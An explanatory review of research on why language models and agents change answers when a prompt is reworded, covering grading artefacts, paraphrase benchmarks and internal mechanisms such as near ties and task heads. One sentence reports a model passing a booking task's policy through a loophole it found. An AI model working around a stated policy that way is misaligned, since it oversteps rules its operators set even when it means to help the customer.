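# Do single-answer tests and multi-step agents share one cause of sensitivity to wording?

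## What is being compared, and what would count as one cause?

Wording sensitivity is the tendency of an AI system to change its answer, or to succeed less often at a task, when someone rewords a request without changing what it asks for. Researchers have found it in language models that answer test questions and in agents, which use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* that most of the work concerns question answering. Evaluators also treat the two cases separately. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluation hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes agents because testing them raises further issues, such as the design of the software around the model.

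It is an open question whether one weakness causes both kinds of failure. If so, cheap single-question tests could stand in for slow, costly agent tests, and one repair to the model might fix both kinds of failure.

### Prompts, tokens and probabilities

A large language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that continues whatever text it is given, called the prompt. The prompt may contain a question, instructions, documents or an earlier conversation. The model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A token averages about four characters, though this estimate can be off by 20–40% for code or for languages other than English (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" reach the model as different sequences of tokens, and nothing in the input marks them as the same request.

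For every token that could come next, the model calculates a score *z*. A standard formula turns the scores into next-token probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The program that runs the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the pick is. With two candidates scored 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 73% and 27%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives about 88% and 12%. At temperature zero, the program takes the token with the highest score. A rewording changes the scores, and when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small change can reverse their order.

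Even at temperature zero, an identical prompt can produce different results from one run to the next, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server. For this reason, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, reran every task five times, although they used temperature zero wherever the model allowed it. These differences are run-to-run variation. Wording sensitivity, strictly speaking, is the additional variation caused by rewording the prompt.

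Formatting changes alter a prompt's layout, letter case or option labels but not its words. Published figures for "prompt sensitivity" do not always separate formatting changes from rewording. For instance, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with twelve prompt templates that differ in the wording of the instruction and in whether letters or numbers label the answers.

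### Single-answer tests and agents

In a single-answer test, the model gets one prompt and a grader marks one final answer. The test still counts as single-answer if the model writes pages of reasoning first, because nothing outside the model responds along the way.

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and chooses its next action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent by its ability to plan, to adapt over several steps with uncertain outcomes and to interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. The model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so a surrounding program, the scaffold, has to supply the instructions and the history. The scaffold also has to offer tools and carry out the actions. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, lists the usual parts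 of a scaffold: a fixed text placed before every call (the system prompt), code that passes the model's commands to the right tool, and code that extracts the final answer.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) represents an agent at time *t* as a pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold, and treats behaviour as produced by both together. The same model in a different scaffold is therefore a different agent. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its reasoning, actions and results in order.

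### One request, followed through both

Rabanser and colleagues give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as an example of phrasings that an agent should treat alike. A streaming customer who wants the monthly charge to stop might use either.

In a single-answer version of the case, the prompt might quote the customer's message and ask which action fits: (A) stop the recurring charge, (B) refund the last payment or (C) move the customer to another price tier. The wording affects the model as soon as it processes the prompt. "Plan" often appears near talk of price tiers, so "end my plan" may shift some probability towards C. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the wording affects it again, because the reasoning is likely to repeat the customer's noun and every later token depends on the text so far.

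Grading can also make scores depend on wording. A model may reply "A" to one phrasing and "The charge should stop" to the other, and a grader that accepts only the letter will mark the longer reply wrong. A second model acting as judge can recognise the two replies as equivalent, but it has a prompt too, and *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges' scores shift with minor changes to that prompt, such as the order in which it lists the marking criteria.

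Suppose the same message goes to a customer-service agent with tools for searching the help pages, opening the account, cancelling and refunding. The scaffold places the message after its system prompt and a description of the tools. If one of the tools is named "cancel_subscription", the first phrasing almost matches that name, while the second shares no words with it. The scaffold's own wording can matter as much as the customer's. In *DABstep* (2025), a benchmark of multi-step data analysis, some models known for strong reasoning scored near 0% with the standard agent prompt, before the researchers tried one written for reasoning models.

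The agent must next decide whether to ask a question, open the account or search the help pages. A search for "end plan" could bring up an article on changing tiers, and that article then becomes part of the prompt for the next call. If the agent opens the account, it finds an entry labelled "Premium subscription" and has to match the customer's word "plan" to that label. Binding is this step of matching an expression in the instruction to an object the agent has come across. A single-answer test that lists all its options in the prompt has no close equivalent, because no better match can turn up later.

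After every action, the scaffold calls the model again with a longer prompt that still contains the customer's sentence, so its wording can affect each call directly. It can also affect later calls indirectly, through what the agent wrote and found earlier. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that agents' mistakes "can propagate and compound" over many turns. But extra steps can also let the agent recover from an early mistake. For example, an agent that searched for the wrong article may open the account, find only one thing there to cancel, and cancel it.

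Graders often judge an agent by the state of its environment at the end of a task. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation, so the phrasing of the closing message matters little. Such grading has its own faults. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better.

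Two sentences that are usually equivalent can differ in meaning in a particular environment. Suppose the customer in the example also pays for a device in instalments, and the account shows an "instalment plan" beside the subscription. "End my plan" is now ambiguous. An agent that asks which plan the customer means, or even picks the wrong one, has not failed on a rewording, because the task has changed. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by designing their rewordings so that each still refers to its intended object in the environment.

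### What "the same cause" could mean

The weakest reading is that the two settings show the same symptom, a loss of accuracy under rewording. Rabanser and colleagues measure it in agents with the ratio

*R* = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1)

where Acc₀ is accuracy on the original instructions and Acc_para is accuracy on the paraphrases. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Nothing stops anyone from applying the formula to a multiple-choice test, and a model might score 0.75 there too, because a rigid grader rejected some correct replies, while the agent scored 0.75 because it passed over the right entry in the account. The numbers would agree and the processes would have nothing in common.

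A stronger reading is that the same process goes wrong inside each model call. The wording "end my plan" would then make the model more likely to choose the wrong option in the test and the wrong action in the agent for the same reason. This reading matters most here, and it is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence about individual calls, not only final scores.

People may also mean that the same remedy would work for both. That is useful to know, but it is weak evidence of a shared cause. A program that rewrote every request into one standard form before the model received it would help in both settings, whatever the reason for the failures. A remedy can also work in only one setting even if the cause is shared. An agent that asks the customer to confirm before it cancels anything will make fewer serious errors, even if each model call remains as sensitive to wording as before,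 but a single-answer test doesn't allow for a confirmation step.

A correlation across models would not show that the two kinds of sensitivity share one cause. If the models that hold up best under rewording in question-answering tests also make the steadiest agents, the reason could be that larger and more capable models are better at two unrelated things. Rabanser and colleagues report that robustness generally improves with model size, so this is a real concern. A more informative test is whether the rewordings that disrupt one model's answers also disrupt the agent built on it. Even then, an overlap might only mean that some tasks are hard in both settings. A missing correlation would not rule out a common process, since one scaffold may correct errors that another lets through.

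In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues come closest to treating these problems as one. They observe that researchers usually treat prompt sensitivity, numerical nondeterminism (the rounding differences that remain at temperature zero) and inconsistent success over repeated attempts as isolated phenomena, but could see them as symptoms of a single deficit in reliability. They therefore measure them together, using twelve metrics grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The grouping is for measurement, and they call it a "working operationalization". It does not show a common mechanism, because an average can combine quantities that arise in quite different ways. Consistency often gets worse with model size while robustness improves, which is hard to reconcile with a single underlying deficit.

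### Four accounts and what each predicts

On the **shared-cause account**, one weakness in single model calls produces both kinds of brittleness, and agents are more brittle only because they make more calls. If so, one could give the model each prompt from an agent's trajectory as a separate question and use its errors to predict which rewordings will make the agent fail and roughly how often.

The **separate-causes account** traces agents' failures mainly to conditions that single-answer tests lack. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) list four: agents receive long and messy inputs, have far more possible outputs, interact continually with an environment, and work through prompts and memory supplied by the scaffold. They examine whether a model's answers about hypothetical scenarios reveal how safely an agent will behave,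 not accuracy under rewording, and they concede that the evidence is preliminary. These different conditions also don't establish separate causes, since the same model does the calculating in both cases. The account predicts that agents will fail on rewordings that the same model handles correctly when asked directly, and that most of these failures will disappear once the agent-specific condition is removed, for example by letting the agent see every label in its environment from the start.

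In a **mixed account**, the first disturbance has a shared source in the model call, and processes specific to agents determine whether it grows or fades. Changing the scaffold while keeping the model and the rewording fixed should then have little effect on the disturbance at the first step but alter how often the agent fails in the end. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025), a study of agents that analyse biological data, gives weak support for this account. It ran one model in three agent frameworks and concluded that a more flexible framework can counteract the model's sensitivity to prompts. The support is weak because the study's three tiers of prompt, from basic to advanced, may differ in content as well as wording.

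According to the **scoring account**, much of the measured sensitivity comes from grading. Hua and colleagues defend it for single-answer tests, arguing that rigid graders mark correct answers wrong when rewording the question changes how the model words its answer. If so, regrading the same answers by meaning should remove most of the variation. The account can be true of single-answer tests but not of agents, whose graders often check a database and ignore the wording of the reply. In that case the question of a common cause would largely disappear, because there would be little real sensitivity in single-answer tests.

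## How much of the sensitivity in single-answer tests comes from the scoring?

Changing only the layout of a prompt moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, by up to 76 percentage points. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found this in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* by varying separators, spacing, letter case and option numbering in 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap between the best and worst of the ten layouts they tried per task was much smaller, at 7.5 points. Still, layout could change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout about 14% of the time.

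Newer models show similar effects. Many tests put a few solved questions before the real one to show what an answer should look like. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates these examples. They tried 30 separators on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B, and they could put any of the three in first place by choosing the separator. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its average of 69.3% indicates that most separators lowered its score far less than "?" did. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the gaps for the open models were only 2 to 10 points.

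In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes on eight models and six multiple-choice tests. They damaged words with typing errors and stray spaces, padded the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks, added text such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and paraphrased the question. For each group of changes, the table shows the largest average loss of accuracy from any one change, in percentage points, for prompts without solved examples.

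| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

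When questions were paraphrased, five of the eight models lost 1.2 points or less and two did slightly better. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points, but the uncertainty is wide (0.7 to 12.4) because there were so few tests. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made the questions easier by using more standard language. Across all types of change, a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking most.

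The largest sensitivity figures come mainly from formatting changes, and rewording affects average scores much less. Neither finding shows whether the models gave worse answers or the graders failed to recognise good ones.

### How a grader can mark a correct answer wrong

One common method, log-likelihood scoring, does not let the model write an answer at all. The scoring program gives the model the question and the options. It then works out how probable the model finds each candidate answer as a continuation of the prompt:

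score(*a*) = Σₖ log *p*(*a*ₖ | prompt, *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ₋₁)

Here *a*ₖ is the *k*-th token of candidate *a*. If the candidates are single letters, the sum has one term. The program takes the candidate with the highest score as the model's answer and compares it with the answer key.

In the question about the customer who writes "end my plan", the correct option is (A), stop the recurring charge. Suppose the model gives a probability of 90% to the token "The", because it is about to write "The charge should stop". It gives 3% to "C" and 2% to "A". The program compares only the probabilities of the letters, so it picks C and marks the model wrong. If the prompt ended with "Reply with one letter", the model might give 85% to "A", and the program would mark it right, even though the model would have chosen the same action both times.

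This can easily happen with the prompt templates that Hua and colleagues used. One asks the model to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", and another ends with "Response:". After the first, the natural next token is "I", so a program that compares the probabilities of the answer letters at that point is comparing tokens that the model is unlikely to produce.

The other common method is rigid answer matching. The model writes freely, and a program searches the reply for an expected string or counts the words it shares with the reference answer. For NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, the usual score is F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", one word of two matches in each direction:

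F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

The answer is fully correct and gets half marks. A prompt that happens to elicit digits would earn full marks for the same knowledge.

Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by probability ranking. When they instead checked whether the start of the model's reply matched the expected answer, the gaps between layouts grew, partly because some layouts led the model to give no valid option.

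In Brittlebench, the model could reason first but had to put its answer letter inside a tag for a program to read. This avoids the problem with log-likelihood scoring, but a correct answer outside the tag still counts as wrong. With solved examples in the prompt and five quotation marks at each end, the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing among four or five options would give 20–25%. A model that misunderstood the questions should not do much worse than guessing, so many of its replies probably contained no letter the program could read.

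### Regrading the same answers by meaning

Hua and colleagues tested whether scoring explains the sensitivity in seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. Another model read the question, the reference answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply matched the reference answer.

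On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, its mean accuracy was 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Hua and colleagues also state that accuracy under the judge varied by 0.17, but that cannot be right, because a range of 0.17 across twelve values requires a standard deviation of at least 0.17/√24, or about 0.035. A range of 0.017 would fit, so the decimal point may be misplaced.

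They also examined whether the templates ranked the models in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation averaged over all pairs of templates. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table compares the two kinds of scoring for the same models, except on SimpleQA, which had no rigid grader. The last column comes from a separate check in which people graded the answers.

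| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same human verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The judge made rankings much more stable on ARC-Challenge, but they remained unstable on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA Diamond, but that includes three proprietary models. Adding models that are clearly stronger or weaker than the rest makes rankings look more stable, because those models keep their places whichever template is used. The correlation of 0.50 among the four other models is not strong evidence of sensitivity, because they are so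 similar in ability that very small changes in score can reorder them.

MATH is an exception. Its rule-based grader, which simplifies algebraic expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, gave rankings as stable as the judge's. The problem is therefore rigid rules rather than rule-based grading in general. The judge also helped with an older model, reducing the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B from 0.14 to 0.02.

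The human check supports a narrower conclusion than Hua and colleagues' claim that templates have "minimal impact on the answer correctness". Three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with every question asked under all twelve templates. For 80 of the 300 questions (27%), the students graded the model's answer correct under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond the share was 48%.

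These percentages overstate the effect of any single change, because a question counts if just one of its twelve results differs. Fleiss' kappa, the agreement statistic from the same check, is a better measure. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is at most 50% for right-or-wrong verdicts. The overall kappa of 0.81 therefore means that two templates picked at random disagree on at most about 9% of questions. For GPQA Diamond, with a kappa of 0.67, the limit is about 16%. These rates are far lower than the swings under rigid scoring, but not negligible.

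Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences other than wording, because the templates also vary labels and layout, and those for MATH use different solved examples. The students had to mark ambiguous answers as wrong, so a difference in how an answer was phrased could change the verdict. Hua and colleagues always took the most probable token but did not rerun identical prompts, so some of the changes may be run-to-run variation.

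Using a model as the judge can also affect the measured sensitivity. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation across templates of 0.020 with a Gemini judge and 0.005 with a GPT judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that a judge comparing two models' replies reversed its preference on 2.0% of prompts when it was run again without changes. Three changes to its instructions raised this to between 2.9% and 5.1%. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs, although these changes explained almost none of the variation in scores. Judges should be steadier when they have a reference answer to compare with, as they did in Hua and colleagues' tests. The judge agreed closely with the students on the combined human sample (a kappa of 0.92), but less closely on NarrativeQA (0.67), where answers are free phrases.

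### How a stable average can hide changed answers

The judge's low standard deviations and the students' changing verdicts are compatible, because they measure different things. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After a rewording, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong but gets 10 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, although a fifth of the results have changed. If a rewording turns a share *L* of all questions from right to wrong and a share *G* from wrong to right, then:

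change in accuracy = *G* − *L*

share of changed results = *G* + *L*

The standard deviation of accuracy across templates depends only on the first quantity. The second matters more to someone who asks a model one question.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks. They generated paraphrases of each question, discarded those too close to the original, and used two automatic checks to remove any that changed its meaning. They then compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all the phrasings. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on a set of mathematics problems either way, but its result changed on 9.7% of them. Since its accuracy stayed the same, about 4.9% of the problems must have gone from wrong to right and about as many from right to wrong.

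Their most quoted figure is that 23.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's results changed on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while its accuracy stayed the same. The graders marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a move from a wrong answer to a refusal counts as a change even though neither is right. On SimpleQA, the same model got only about 1% of questions right, yet 21.8% of its results changed, so nearly all of those changes must have been between wrong answers and non-answers. Such changes still show sensitivity to wording, but not the loss of correct answers that the 23.1% figure might suggest.

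Rigid matching is unlikely to explain these changes, because the graders used a rubric for factual answers and treated equivalent numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same. People agreed that the two versions of a question meant the same thing in 92–98% of cases, so a few paraphrases may have changed the question. As in Hua and colleagues' work, there is no direct estimate of run-to-run variation.

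Models can lose more correct answers to rephrasing than they gain. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, all 13 models had lower average accuracy across the phrasings than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. *The Wording Effect* (2026) similarly reports that eight models lost correct answers to rephrasing more often than they gained them. This could happen because the models were familiar with the published wording or because the paraphrases were slightly less clear than the originals.

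Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, removed the matching problem in another way. They converted every reply to a standard label, so that "1" and "A" counted as the same choice, and measured how often a model gave its own most common answer. On questions with a fixed correct answer, this consistency averaged 0.94 under paraphrasing, so about 6% of answers still differed from the most common one. It averaged 0.87 under formatting changes and 0.49 when they reordered the options, but the last figure is informative only if their program traced each letter back to the option it stood for.

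A related experiment on irrelevant text gives stronger evidence that such changes are not just noise. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed long strings of made-up words before questions without changing the questions themselves. They collected 20 answers to each question with the strings and 20 without, had a model grade the replies, and subtracted the differences that random sampling alone would produce. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by 2.1 points, but its accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 4.6 points. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by 26 points. GPT-5.5 was steadier. Its average accuracy rose by 0.3 points, its accuracy on individual questions moved by an average of 2.4 points, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 10 points. The experiment did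 not test rewording, but it shows that a stable average can hide real changes in answers, even after accounting for random variation between runs and rigid grading.

Scoring errors and real changes in the answers can also occur in the same test. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) tested short answers to questions about images and compared the official scores with scores corrected by a judge. Rewriting the prompt lowered both scores, so the models' answers got worse. Changing only the surrounding context lowered the official score more than the corrected one, so part of that loss came from correct answers whose form the official grader rejected.

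In single-answer tests, scoring explains much of the change in averages and rankings across wordings when graders are rigid. It explains much less of the change in individual answers, which persists under judges, human graders and standardised labels.

### Does the scoring account extend to agents?

This explanation is harder to apply to agents whose graders check a database, because the wording of the final message does not affect the score, though errors in the answer key still can.

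For an agent, the nearest equivalent to a correct multiple-choice answer marked wrong is a correct action expressed as a tool call that the scaffold cannot read. Suppose the agent correctly decides to cancel the subscription but, echoing the customer's words, calls a tool named "end_plan". The scaffold rejects the call because it recognises only "cancel_subscription".

*Augur* (2026), which describes a system for rehearsing product and policy decisions, tested three models on 11 cases in which they had to choose among five permitted actions. With a generic prompt, the models proposed actions outside the list, such as "rollback", and the scoring program marked these wrong. With the prompt that the system uses in practice, they got between 6 and 8 of the 11 cases right, and one model went from 0% to 73%. A lenient judge might have accepted some of the rejected proposals as equivalent to a permitted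 action, but a program that can carry out only the five permitted actions could not have executed them.

Hua and colleagues could regrade the written answers from single-answer tests by meaning, but regrading can't turn the rejected cancellation into a success, because the customer is still paying. A developer would have to make the scaffold accept the call and run the agent again. This is a failure of the agent as a whole, even if the model understood the request perfectly. The agent may also recover if the scaffold returns an error message, because the model can then try again with the correct name.

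The same distinction applies to unit tests, which run a program and check its output. In HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions, damaged words in the prompt reduced Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. Romanou and colleagues found that the models had copied the broken spellings into their code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number". The logic was often sound, but the code did not run, so it was correct to score it as a failure.

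Some evidence suggests that answers can change in systems that use tools even when rigid comparison is not the cause. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) measured how often a system that searches a collection of documents before answering changed its answers when the collection changed. After subtracting the changes between identical runs, the rate was 7.3 percentage points by exact comparison and 8.8 by meaning. However, these changes came from the documents rather than from rewording, and the estimates rest on only 100 questions.

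## What happens inside a model when a rewording changes its answer?

Some answers change under rewording even when the grader judges them by meaning, so the model's calculation must have changed. The simplest explanation is that the model was already close to giving the other answer. This explains which answers change easily, but not why rewording has any effect. Three papers from 2026 look for that effect inside the model.

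### Near ties

A near tie is a point at which a model gives two continuations almost equal probability. In the subscription example, suppose the model has to choose between (A) stop the recurring charge and (C) move the customer to another price tier. The log-odds of A against C are

log-odds = log(*p*_A / *p*_C)

If A and C share nearly all the probability, log-odds of 0.3 give A a probability of about 57%. Suppose replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan" lowers the log-odds by 0.5, to −0.2. A's probability falls to 45%, and a program that always takes the more probable token switches to C. If the log-odds had started at 3.0, the same rewording would have lowered A's probability from 95% to 92%, and the answer would have stayed A.

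The rewording shifts the log-odds equally in both cases but changes only one answer. The number of changed answers therefore depends on both how strongly wording affects the model and how many questions are near ties.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, an early study of the subject, looked for a link between confidence and sensitivity. They asked each question with 12 prompt templates and calculated how often two templates disagreed about whether the model was right. If *k* of the 12 answers to a question are correct, its score is

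*S* = *k*(12 − *k*) / 66

where 66 is the number of pairs of templates. A question with 11 correct answers scores 0.17, and one with nine scores 0.41. The average over all questions is the PromptSensiScore.

They compared these scores with the confidence of three models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options. They measured confidence as the probability of the model's most likely token, averaged over the templates. Each model was most confident on the questions with the lowest sensitivity, as one would expect if near ties account for many of the changes.

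Zhuo and colleagues go further and call sensitivity "essentially a reflection of the model's confidence level". A correlation can't establish this, because a hard question could cause both low confidence and unstable answers. Their measure also leaves out the probability of the second most likely answer. An answer with a probability of 45% is in a near tie if another has 44%, but not if the other four options have about 14% each.

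The PromptSensiScore can also make a more capable model look more sensitive, because a model that gets a question wrong under every template counts as perfectly stable on that question. On HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, Llama-3-70B had a sensitivity score of 0.07 and an average accuracy of 70.8%, while GPT-4o had a score of 0.15 and an accuracy of 79.8%. Llama tended to fail the hard problems whatever the prompt, while GPT-4o solved some of them under certain prompts.

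### How far a rewording moves the hidden state

A language model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates through a stack of layers. The model calculates the next-token probabilities from the last token's final hidden state. Rewording a prompt usually changes the hidden states even when the meaning stays the same, so it can change the probabilities.

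Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, estimate how large the resulting change can be. They start from a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as a straight line over short distances:

log π(*y* | *h*₁) − log π(*y* | *h*₀) ≈ ∇log π(*y* | *h*₀) · Δ*h*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *h*₀ is the hidden state at a given layer for the original prompt, and *h*₁ is the hidden state for the reworded one.
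- Δ*h* is the difference, *h*₁ − *h*₀.
- *y* is a possible next token, usually the letter of the correct option.
- π(*y* | *h*) is the probability that the model gives to *y* when it continues from hidden state *h*.
- ∇log π is the gradient, which lists how fast the log-probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. This gives an approximate upper bound:

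|log π(*y* | *h*₁) − log π(*y* | *h*₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(*y* | *h*₀)‖ · ‖Δ*h*‖

If the gradient has length 0.1 and the rewording moves the hidden state by 5, the log-probability changes by at most about 0.5. It changes that much only if the hidden state moves along the gradient, and barely changes if the hidden state moves at right angles to it.

Liu and Chu calculated the bound for 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that it rose through the layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, on ARC-Challenge science questions, ‖Δ*h*‖ grew from near 0 to about 70, enough to outweigh a falling gradient. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, in contrast to an image classifier whose middle layers drew pictures of the same class together.

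The comparison is uneven because the classifier's vectors were scaled to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling. Hidden states in language models usually get longer from layer to layer, so the distance between them can grow even if their directions stay the same.

A high bound also allows a large change but doesn't show that one occurs, so Liu and Chu compared the bound with the PromptSensiScore. Within each family of models, those with a higher average bound were also more sensitive to wording. Liu and Chu call the correlation strong, but each family contains only two or three models, and any two points lie on a straight line.

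They also tried to test the cause directly. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from the reworded prompt, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. Without the replacement, the log-probability of the correct letter in Qwen1.5-4B differed by an average of 2.49 between the two prompts, or about a twelvefold difference in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three-quarters of the way through to 0.73, or about twofold. All 11 models followed this pattern. But copying part of one calculation into another should make their results more alike whatever made them differ, so the experiment is weak evidence that distance itself is the cause.

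A letter's probability can also change without changing the option that the model would choose, as in the example of log-likelihood scoring. Some of the 12 templates that Liu and Chu took from *ProSA* end with "Answer:", which may make all the letters more likely. They also found that in all but two models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did, which fits this interpretation.

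Typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by errors in spacing, punctuation or letter case. Paraphrases of one to three words moved it least. This agrees with Romanou and colleagues' finding that damaged words lowered every model's accuracy more than paraphrasing did.

### Parts of the model that name the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify components that respond differently to different prompts. Each layer of a model contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they studied most closely, has 1,024 heads. Researchers can translate a head's output into words by applying the step that normally turns the model's final hidden state into next-token scores.

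For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", the output of one head translates to words such as "cities" and "towns". The same head gives similar words for "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", although that prompt does not contain the word "city". When the question is which company makes a product, the head's output translates to "companies". Yang and colleagues call such heads lexical task heads. The output of other heads, called retrieval heads, translates to the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

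The study compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it, across 17 simple tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and translating single words. On average, the two styles had 73% of their lexical task heads in common. A head counts as a lexical task head if one of its top ten words describes the task in at least 10% of prompts, which is a loose criterion. The choice of describing words is also subjective, but lists written by three other language models yielded comparable heads.

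To test whether these heads affect the answer, Yang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal activity from one run into another. They ran the model on many prompts with a clear task, such as "The capital city of Japan is", and recorded each lexical task head's output at the last token. They averaged these outputs so that the average would represent the task rather than a particular answer such as "Tokyo". They then gave the model a prompt with no stated task, such as "Japan:", and replaced the heads' outputs with a scaled-up version of the average. If the model now answers "Tokyo", the heads must have supplied the missing task.

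The patch recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Averaged outputs from instructions and from examples worked about equally well, as did those from differently worded instructions. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. These results are good evidence that different prompts for one task can produce the same internal signal, though for some tasks that signal accounts for only a small part of performance.

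Prompts that led to correct answers also activated more of the shared heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that led to wrong answers. Yang and colleagues then took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts, which repaired some of the failures. As they increased the strength of the patch, more retrieval heads produced the correct answer.

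The repair shows that a stronger task signal can correct an answer. It doesn't prove that a weak signal caused the original error, because a stronger signal might also help a model that failed for another reason.

### When a prompt suggests another task

A prompt can also activate the heads for a different task. Yang and colleagues gave the model the examples "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea" and asked it to complete "Bluesmobile:". They wanted the producer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country of origin, so the example fits either task. Such prompts activated the producer heads less and the country heads more than prompts with clear examples did.

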